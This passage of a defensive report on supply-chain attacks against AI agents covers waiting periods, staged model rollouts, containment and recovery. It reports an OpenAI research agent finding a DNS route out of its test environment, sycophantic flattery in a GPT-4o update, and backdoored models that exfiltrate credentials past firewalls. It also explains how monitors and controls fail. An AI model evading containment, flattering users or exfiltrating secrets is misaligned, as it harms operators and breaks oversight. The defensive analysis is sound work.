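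The attacks on parts made for agents lasted much longer. The harmful version of postmark-mcp was available for roughly a week, so a three-day wait would have ended before it was removed. The cloned Paperclip skills stayed malicious for 22 days, one day longer than Snyk's 21-day wait. These are only two cases, but they suggest that operators should wait longer for skills and tool servers than for ordinary packages, and rely less on the wait.

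These times also come only from attacks that somebody discovered. They exclude malicious releases that nobody has noticed, so they make waiting look more effective than it is.

#### Changes that no wait applies to

Waiting periods delay new versions, so they don't stop an attacker who redirects an existing version label to malicious code. On June 24, 2026, an attacker did this to 23 version labels of codfish/semantic-release-action, a component of automated build jobs. Pinning to a commit would have helped, but Schneider warns that an update tool can later move the pin to whatever commit the label points to, including the attacker's. Waiting also doesn't help when the change is on a remote tool server or a web page that a skill tells the agent to read.

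A skill's behavior can also change through a package it depends on. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a skill's script requested a package without naming a version. Reviewers found nothing harmful because the harmful version did not exist yet. A waiting period for skill updates would not have stopped the attack, since the skill's own files never changed. A machine-wide waiting period of the kind PyPI recommends should at least have delayed the harmful version.

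Whether a waiting period stops a malicious update depends more on how quickly someone notices the attack than on how the attacker got in. GitHub says waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system, but this is too pessimistic about compromised build systems. When TanStack's build system was compromised, outsiders noticed the malicious packages within half an hour, and users who waited a few days were safe.

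Attackers can respond to a waiting period by writing code that does nothing for the first week. Researchers may still spot the malicious code by reading it, but they can't spot malicious behavior by reading a model's weights. Waiting a month before installing a new model therefore gives little assurance unless someone is testing that exact version.

### Do waiting periods delay security fixes?

A rule that delays malicious releases also delays security fixes, and delaying fixes may be getting riskier. *Protect The Shire* (2026), an announcement from the website software project WordPress, mentions a recent Chrome browser release with 429 security fixes and predicts a year of tension between updating quickly and waiting. AI tools help both attackers and defenders find flaws, so attackers may exploit a flaw sooner after its fix is released.

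Waiting periods usually exempt security fixes. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, and Hex, the package tool for the Elixir programming language, ends the wait automatically if the installed version has a published security warning. PyPI advises operators who wait to also scan for known vulnerabilities.

This exemption is fairly hard to abuse because it depends on a warning about the old version, which the publisher of the new version may not control. An exemption based on the release notes would be much weaker, since an attacker could call a malicious version a security fix. Schneider expects attackers to try this on people, by pairing a malicious release with an urgent request to update by hand. However, a fix without a public warning still has to wait like any other release.

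### Who looks if everybody waits?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait to install updates use everyone else as unpaid testers, and that this can't work if everyone waits. If attacks were discovered only when they harmed someone, a universal three-day wait would delay the harm until the fourth day.

A participant in a forum discussion of the essay replied that scanners, not victims, had found the malware in Trivy and LiteLLM. The evidence for LiteLLM is less clear, because users reported the March releases to PyPI. Other cases support the reply better. Automated scanners found the malicious versions of agent-framework and TanStack's packages, and PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx in response to reports from researchers it trusts. The automated scanners examine new uploads whether or not anyone installs them.

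The objection is therefore weak for npm and PyPI, where security companies compete to find malware first. It is stronger for skills, which fewer people scan, and for models, whose harmful behaviour may appear only in use. quad's *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes giving each release to some users before others. This would guarantee early users, but they would still bear the risk.

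The essay proposes an upload queue. The registry would accept a release, let scanners and volunteers examine it, and offer it to the public only after a delay. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes most new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue would also protect people who have never heard of waiting periods. The registry could notify all of a project's maintainers about each pending release. Many earlier attackers published without the maintainers' knowledge, so a notification might have exposed them before anyone installed the release.

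WordPress introduced a queue in June 2026 for its more than 78,000 plugins and themes. New plugin versions now wait up to 24 hours before they install automatically. According to *Automated Security Review*, several AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes during the wait, and WordPress blocks releases with a high risk score. Skill registries could copy this design, though their scanners would have the weaknesses described earlier.

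### A staged rollout for a new model

Once the wait is over, the operator can still limit how many systems receive the new version. Suppose the forty programmers at the invented company each run five agent sessions a day, or 200 in total. A staged rollout of a new version of its downloaded model could go like this:

1. **Shadow running.** For a week, the company sends a copy of every request to the new version while the old one does the work. The harness records the new version's tool calls without carrying them out.
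2. **A small first group.** Four programmers from different teams switch to the new version. Their machines hold no credentials for publishing releases or reaching customer data.
3. **Monitoring.** The company watches for unfamiliar network addresses, attempts to read credentials and tool calls that the task doesn't explain. It also tracks ordinary measures such as failed tests, cost and complaints.
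4. **A stop rule.** Before starting, the company decides what will halt the rollout and who can halt it. One unexplained attempt to read a credential is enough.
5. **Widening.** If nothing happens for two weeks, half the programmers switch, and the rest follow a week later.

Shadow running uses real documents, customer names and tools, so it may activate a trigger that a test with invented data would miss. It becomes less realistic when the new version chooses a different tool call from the old one, because no real tool has produced the result it needs. The company could continue those tasks in an isolated copy of its systems with fake credentials.

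The rule for stopping a rollout has to treat rare, dangerous actions differently from ordinary faults. One stolen credential in 1,000 sessions would barely change any average, so a rule based on averages would let the rollout continue.

The company should also widen the group in a few clear steps. Surfing Complexity's *The hidden trade-offs of fine-grained progressive rollouts* (2025) explains that a very gradual rollout spreads a fault's effects over time, which makes it harder to see that the update caused them. If half the programmers switch on Monday and only they have problems on Tuesday, the cause is easy to guess.

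### The chance of catching a rare backdoor

If a backdoor activates in a share p of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one activation in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. The table also shows the chance that monitoring notices at least one activation, under two assumptions. In the third column, the monitor has an independent 50% chance of noticing each activation. In the fourth, there is a 50% chance that the monitor recognises this kind of attack at all, in which case it notices every activation.

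| Sessions | At least one activation | Noticed, if each activation has a 50% chance | Noticed, if the monitor catches all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 7,000 | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% | 48% |

The last column is probably more realistic for a backdoor that always runs the same command, like the one Haryati and Zychlinski trained. If the monitor misses the command once, it is likely to miss it every time, and more sessions can't raise the chance above 50%.

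All the figures fall to zero if the trigger is a date after the rollout ends, or a task or customer that never comes up in the first group. A first stage without incidents is therefore weak evidence against a backdoor whose trigger the attacker chose with rollouts in mind.

Even for a random trigger, the company's four programmers run too few sessions. At 20 a day between them, they would need ten weeks to reach 1,000 and well over a year to reach 7,000. Shadow running on all 200 daily sessions would reach 1,000 in one week and 7,000 in seven, which makes it the most useful stage for a small operator.

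A large vendor has better odds. If it runs a million sessions a day and gives 1% of them to a new version, the backdoor has a 63% chance of activating at least once on the first day. But the vendor would have to recognise one bad session among 10,000. Its rollout also offers no protection if the vendor planted the backdoor.

Malware that runs at every start, like the credential stealers in LiteLLM, activates in the first session. Staging would expose four machines instead of forty, but the credentials on one machine can be enough for an attacker, so the machines in the first group should hold few credentials.

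### Two updates that went wrong by accident

#### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its checks.

The automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, so the A/B test partly counted the sycophancy as an improvement.

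The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the system prompt to reduce it. It began restoring the old version on April 28, which took about 24 hours.

This fault appeared in ordinary conversations with a huge number of users, so it was far easier to notice than a rare backdoor. Releasing the update to a small group first still didn't stop it, because OpenAI was watching the wrong measures and overruled the people who had doubts. The company has since promised to let such doubts block a launch even when the measurements look good, and to let volunteers try some updates earlier.

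#### CrowdStrike's Falcon update

The second failure happened on July 19, 2024, when CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks, without staging the rollout. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The update was a configuration file, not new program code. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file's format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier files and the test files accepted anything in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. The July update was the first to check that field, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

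Testing on a small group would almost certainly have revealed the fault, because computers crashed soon after they received the file. An analyst quoted by Cybersecurity Dive said CrowdStrike already released some other Falcon updates in stages. It had not done so for these configuration files.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages. An update goes first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones. CrowdStrike allows time to collect data after each step and restores the old version if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files.

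Agents' settings have the same weak point. A harmful hook in Claude Code's hourly settings update could reach all forty programmers on the same morning, even if the company carefully stages new versions of the program. So a staged rollout has to cover every part that can change what the agent does.

### Legal duties to update

Legal requirements to release security updates quickly can conflict with waiting periods and staged rollouts. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay". Where applicable, security updates must install automatically by default, but users must be able to turn this off or postpone an update. In the text adopted in 2024, these duties apply from December 11, 2027.

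The act does not forbid operators from waiting before they install updates. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers. According to its introductory text, the automatic-update requirement does not cover components of other products, or products for professional networks where users would not expect such updates. The act also largely exempts open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

Releasing a security fix in stages is harder to justify, because customers in the last group stay vulnerable the longest. The act requires only that the fix be installed within "an appropriate timeframe" and doesn't specify a number of days. A rollout over a day or two seems easy to defend, but one lasting several weeks would be difficult to justify if attackers were already using the flaw.

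Reporting duties began earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident, including one that could put malicious code into its product. A malicious release through a vendor's own channel would very likely qualify. Early reports could make waiting periods more effective if the authorities or the vendor quickly warn users.

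The act also requires manufacturers to deliver security fixes separately from new features where this is technically feasible. For agents, this could remove much of the conflict between patching quickly and waiting. The hypothetical company could install a small fix to the harness the same day and still hold back new prompts, tools and model versions for a week. If the vendor puts everything into one release, the company has to accept or delay all of it.

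## How is the damage limited and a bad update undone?

When a malicious update passes every check, the operator can still limit the damage by restricting which credentials are on the machine, which addresses the machine can contact and which data the agent can change. These limits can hold even if nobody realises the update is harmful. They rarely prevent all the damage, so the operator also needs a way to return the system to a clean state.

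Matsuoka considers such limits more dependable than tests of the model. Checking whether an action is on a list of permitted actions gives a definite answer, while searching a model for a hidden malicious policy is open-ended. For example, an agent can't delete a read-only file even if its weights contain a malicious policy.

### Limits that a bad update can't change

A limit works only if the harmful update can't alter or avoid it. A rule in the system prompt is weak, since Haryati and Zychlinski's altered model ran its command in every trial where the prompt forbade it. A permission check in the harness can stop a backdoored model, but an update to the harness could remove the check. The check also wouldn't have stopped the credential stealers in LiteLLM's releases, which were ordinary programs that never made a tool call. The strongest limits are therefore those enforced by the operating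 system, the network or an outside service.

Malware can steal only the credentials it can reach. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend keeping permanent credentials out of the agent's environment and fetching short-lived ones when a task needs them. In October, the attacker was testing AWS credentials stolen through LiteLLM within about four and a half hours. Credentials that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by then. But malware that is still running can steal the next credentials too, and the TanStack attacker used a short-lived token immediately.

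Some other system also has to store the permanent keys and issue the temporary ones, which makes it an attractive target. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean software forum, points out that LiteLLM's gateway has this weakness because it keeps all of an organisation's model keys in one database.

Matsuoka recommends a separate system that refuses bulk deletions unless someone approves them through another channel. With such a system, the instruction in Amazon Q Developer to delete cloud resources would have needed a person's approval even if its code had worked. The agent's account should also be unable to access backups or shorten how long they are kept, and at least one backup should be offline or under separate administration.

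A decoy secret is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to log in with it is almost certainly an attack. It works regardless of how the attacker stole it. The alarm comes only after the theft, when the real credentials on the same machine have probably been stolen too, but it could still reveal the theft days sooner. If an attacker tried the stolen logins within hours, as in October, the decoy would trigger the alarm in that time.

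### A network restriction that failed and one that worked

Haryati and Zychlinski tested network restrictions on their altered model, which tries to send out a planted fake credential. A firewall that blocked every direct connection to the internet failed because it still allowed name lookups, which computers use to find the numerical address behind a website's name. The credential leaked through those lookups in five of the six tool-call formats they tried.

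A stricter lookup server stopped the leak by answering only for names on an approved list. The model still ran its command, but the server refused the lookups and forwarded nothing. The server also logged the refused lookups, which gave the defenders evidence of the attack. Such a log is useful only if someone reads it, and it needs protection because it now contains the secret. On the agent's machine, the command reported success even though nothing had left the network, so an investigator should not rely on the agent's records alone.

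Real incidents suggest that this gap is common. Haryati and Zychlinski describe an OpenAI research agent that had no malicious training but found the same route out of its test environment and used it to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused tool use for its most capable models until it had added an approved list and blocked the route at two layers.

A list of approved addresses does not stop data from leaking through an address on the list. Most coding agents need access to GitHub, for example. The Hacker News (2026) reports that malware in the campaign behind the March attack on LiteLLM created repositories in victims' own GitHub organisations and uploaded stolen data there. To block this, the operator would also have to restrict what the agent's GitHub account can do.

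### Which controls close every route?

Matsuoka uses cut sets to work out which combinations of controls are sufficient. A cut set is a group of conditions such that removing all of them closes every route an attack could take to the harmful outcome. It is minimal if leaving any one of them in place would keep a route open.

Matsuoka's analysis considers large-scale destruction by many agents that share a dormant malicious rule. One of the deployments it models is an isolated agent that runs tools in a disposable workspace. This agent can't change its startup settings, exchange messages with other agents or contact outside addresses, and the operator can restore the workspace from a saved copy.

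| Condition | Meaning | In the isolated agent |
|---|---|---|
| I | A malicious rule is present | Possible |
| D | The rule survives until it is needed | Possible, for example in the weights |
| T | Something activates the rule | Possible |
| A | The agent has the power to act on it | Possible inside the workspace |
| W | Valuable data is within reach | Only what is in the workspace |
| U | Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage | Blocked by the saved copy |
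| R_I | A release carries the rule to many agents | Possible |
| R_S | Many agents acquire the rule after release, for example from shared memory | Harder, because the startup settings are fixed |
| R_T | The trigger reaches many agents | Blocked by the isolation |
| R_P | Agents pass the rule to one another | Blocked by the isolation |

Every route needs the first six conditions, which Matsuoka combines into a common core, C. The symbol ∧ means "and":

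- C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U
- Rule in a release: C ∧ R_I ∧ R_T
- Rule added after release: C ∧ R_S ∧ R_T
- Rule spread between agents: C ∧ R_P

Removing any one of the six conditions in C closes all three routes, so each condition is a minimal cut set by itself. Defenders who can't reliably remove any of these conditions have to stop the rule or its trigger from reaching many agents. They have to remove R_P to close the last route, and they can close the other two by removing either R_T, which both need, or both R_I and R_S, which close one route each. This gives two more minimal cut sets, {R_T, R_P} and {R_I, R_S, R_P}.

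The operator has removed both {U} and {R_T, R_P} from the isolated agent. A backdoor could still destroy the workspace's contents, but the operator would restore them and other agents would be unaffected.

#### Why scanning or filtering alone is not enough

The next table assumes that each control does its own job perfectly.

| Control | Rule in a release | Rule added later | Rule spread between agents |
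|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning model files | Closed for models, open for skills and plugins | Open | Open |
| Filtering prompts for triggers | Closed, if the trigger arrives in a prompt | Closed, if the trigger arrives in a prompt | Open |
| Blocking messages between agents | Open | Open | Closed |
| Checking every action outside the agent | Closed | Closed | Closed |

A scan of the model files can't find a rule that the agent later reads from its memory. A prompt filter can't stop a trigger that needs no prompt, such as the date in SilentCall. Filters also miss attacks they are meant to catch. Matsuoka cites a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in which attackers who adapted to the defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

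Blocking the spread between agents doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that, on average, each infected agent in one group infects a others in its own group and b in a second group, while each infected agent in the second group infects c in the first and d others in its own. If a and d are both below 1, the infection would die out within either group alone. According to Matsuoka, it can still grow across the two groups if bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

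With Matsuoka's invented figures of a = 0.75, b = 0.40, c = 0.55 and d = 0.45, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375, so the infection grows. Isolating messages, fixing the startup settings and removing infected agents faster might reduce the figures to a = 0.35, b = 0.08, c = 0.10 and d = 0.12. The left side is then 0.008 and the right side is 0.572, so the infection dies out.

#### Where the analysis stops

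The result about outside checks holds only if every action passes through the check. If the check covers only the model's tool calls, lifecycle hooks like those in the HookPry experiments and ordinary programs in a compromised package bypass it. The analysis is also purely logical, so an operator can't use it to estimate how likely any of the routes is.

Restoring a backup can recover destroyed data, but it doesn't make a stolen password secret again, and most of the real attacks described earlier aimed to steal credentials. Matsuoka lists five conditions for theft through an agent: access to a secret, an active trigger, permission to act, a way out of the network and someone able to receive the data. Removing any of them prevents the theft. An operator whose main worry is theft should therefore spend more effort on credentials and network access than on backups.

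### What the limits cost

The safest setting is to give the agent no network access, but then it can't install packages, read online documentation or call outside services. Haryati and Zychlinski say that most agents would no longer be useful. A list of approved addresses preserves more of the agent's abilities, but someone has to maintain it. If each of the forty programmers at the invented company needs one new address a month and each request takes ten minutes to check, the checks take almost seven hours a month.

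Strict control of tool calls also limits which tasks agents can complete. CaMeL, a system that prevents untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while keeping its security guarantee, according to Matsuoka. Someone also has to write and update the rules for such a system.

Operators often leave such protections off to avoid these drawbacks. In AgentWorm, a 2026 study that Matsuoka summarises, researchers spread a harmful instruction between OpenClaw agents in a laboratory. No full chain of infection succeeded when the agents ran in a sandbox, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on. Written warnings to the agent were easier to add but much less effective, lowering the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%.

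The inconvenience can also lead people to loosen an existing limit, as LiteLLM did with its release approvals in October. A moderate limit that programmers accept may therefore protect an operator better than a strict one with many exceptions.

### Recovering from a bad update

Recovery starts with limiting what the affected agents can do, because investigators may not yet know which part is harmful. Matsuoka recommends revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing connections, making shared storage read-only and turning off synchronisation between agents. Investigators should also save the logs and record hashes of the weights, skills, settings and memory, since the later steps will overwrite evidence.

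#### Stop updates and remove the attacker's access

The operator turns off automatic updates so that a second malicious release can't replace the first. The publisher has to block new releases and take away the attacker's publishing access, which PyPI's first quarantine of agent-framework did not do.

The publisher also has to remove all the attacker's access at the same time, because someone with one working credential may be able to steal the replacements for the others. According to SOCRadar, Aqua Security, which makes the Trivy scanner, replaced credentials after a theft in late February 2026, but not all at once, which left a way back in. The Hacker News reports that on March 19 the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of one Trivy component to malicious code. Five days later, they attacked LiteLLM.

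LiteLLM responded more drastically in October. Jensen and Wang say the company locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. It then treated every token it owned as stolen. This stopped normal development until the company could let people back in, but it didn't need to know exactly which accounts the attacker controlled.

#### Return to a known good version

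The last version released before a known attack may also be compromised, because the attacker may have had access for longer than anyone knows. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared each of its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code, searched them for signs of the malware and published the hashes of the clean files. Like a reproducible build, this check would miss a harmful change in the source code itself.

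Operators who used LiteLLM's official Docker image in March had nothing to undo because its dependencies were pinned. In October, the image itself was malicious, but customers who used the separate enterprise registry were unaffected, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*. Pinning the image to an earlier hash would have kept the old files in place.

Installing an old version over a bad one may not be enough. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling version 1.106.2. The order matters because the malware ran whenever Python started, and the usual installer is a Python program. This malware also left the attacker a way back in, so rebuilding the whole machine is safer.

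An updater that blocks forced downgrades may also prevent a return to an earlier version after a bad update. The publisher can solve this by releasing the old files again under a new version number.

#### Replace every exposed credential

The operator should revoke exposed credentials immediately, working from a clean machine, and give new ones only to machines that it has rebuilt. Otherwise the malware can steal the replacements.

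Stolen credentials can stay dangerous for months. The Hacker News reports that on July 2, more than three months after the March attack, the FBI warned that attackers were likely to use credentials from the campaign long after the theft. The attacker broke in using a key that LiteLLM had accidentally published more than four months earlier.

The documented losses from the March campaign are serious but incomplete:

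- Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. A hacking group claimed to have Mercor's data, but the company declined to say whether the claim was connected or whether anyone had taken customer data, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.
- The EU's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy attack and taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, The Hacker News reports. This loss came from the same campaign, but not from LiteLLM.
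- The list of more than 2,500 possibly exposed organisations is not a count of victims, The Hacker News stresses. The security company CloudSEK compiled it from about 434,000 stolen files, which do not show whether anyone used the credentials in them.

An organisation can't tell from such lists whether someone will use its credentials later, so CloudSEK and LiteLLM both advise replacing them without waiting for proof.

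#### Rebuild the rest of the agent

Restoring a model's old weights removes a backdoor from the weights but doesn't undo changes the backdoored model made elsewhere. Suppose the model ran for two weeks and saved a note telling future sessions to send error reports to the attacker's address. After the rollback, the clean model reads the note and may follow it. The bad version could also have changed a skill, added a hook or written flawed code into the company's own projects.

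In May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud malware added hooks to the settings of coding agents and code editors. These hooks ran its credential stealer again at the start of a later session. Matsuoka points out that neither clearing the conversation nor replacing the model would have removed them.

Each part of the agent needs its own kind of reset. The table follows Matsuoka's recommendations:

| Part | How to reset it |
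|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Replace them with a known good version and withdraw anything made from the bad one |
| Tokenizer, chat template and loading code | Reinstall them along with the weights |
| Memory and stored experience | Isolate the store and rebuild it from records whose origin is known |
| Startup prompt and settings | Restore a signed copy from a place the agent can't change |
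| Skills, plugins and hooks | Uninstall them, rebuild the runtime and replace every credential they could reach |
| Permissions and the data the agent could change | Revoke and reissue the permissions, and check the data for damage |

Cleaning up the agents' memory probably takes the most work. If the invented company's agents ran 200 sessions a day for ten working days and saved one note per session, checking all 2,000 notes at one minute each would take over 33 hours. The company could instead restore the memory from before the update, but it would lose two weeks of useful notes. To do this, it must already keep dated copies that the agents can't alter.

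Models derived from the bad agent are easy to overlook. They include quantized copies, fine-tuned versions and any smaller model that the company trained on the agent's task records. Boisvert and colleagues showed that such records can carry a backdoor. The company can find all the derived models only if it recorded which model and data each one came from.

The operator should then restore the agents' network access and permissions in stages, with decoy secrets in place. It also needs to prevent the harmful notes or settings from returning through other agents or old backups.

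### When the vendor has retired the old model

A customer without the weights of a hosted model can't restore an old version themselves, but they can ask the vendor to bring back one it has retired. In 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, but it had replaced that version only days before. A vendor may be less willing to bring back a model it retired months ago.

If the vendor refuses, the invented company could switch to a competitor's model, or to another model from the same vendor if that one doesn't have the fault too. For urgent work, it could use its small downloaded model and accept weaker results. It could also keep the suspect model but take away its shell, credentials and network access, so that it could only suggest code changes. A programmer would have to review every suggestion carefully, because a backdoored model could still write insecure code.

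Switching is much faster if the company prepares for it. The same prompts and skills may work differently with another model, so the company should regularly test a second model in its harness. It can also negotiate a contract that keeps the old version available for some months after each new release. The company has to clean the agent's memory and settings before any replacement model reads them.
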